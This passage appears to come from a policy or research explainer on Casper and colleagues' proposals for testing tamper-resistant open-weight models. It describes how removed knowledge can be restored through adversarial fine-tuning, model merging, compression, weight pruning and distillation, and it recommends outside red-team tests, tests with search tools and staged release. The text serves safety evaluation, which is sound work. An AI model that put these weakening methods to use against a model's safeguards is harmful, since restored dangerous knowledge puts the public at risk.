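Testing would have to go beyond a standard fine-tuning run. People also merge models, compress them, delete some of their weights and train new models on their outputs, and researchers have seldom tested tamper-resistant models against these changes. Fine-tuning also has many settings, and a defence that withstands one may fail under another. Developers of unlearning methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that withstood more than several hundred training steps when another team attacked it. An outside team should therefore try to restore the knowledge, using the removed documents and taking enough time to find good settings. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open model for which the developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning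 tests before release, and OpenAI didn't try restoring the filtered documents.

The developer would also have to test the model with search tools. Human experts search their own fields more effectively than beginners do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also search it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. They propose comparing models with and without the knowledge on difficult, realistic tasks, with both able to look things up. If the two did equally well, removing the knowledge would offer little protection against an attacker who connects the model to the internet.

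*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise advises developers not to rely on filtering alone. Casper and colleagues also suggest giving access to a limited group before publishing the weights, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change the model.
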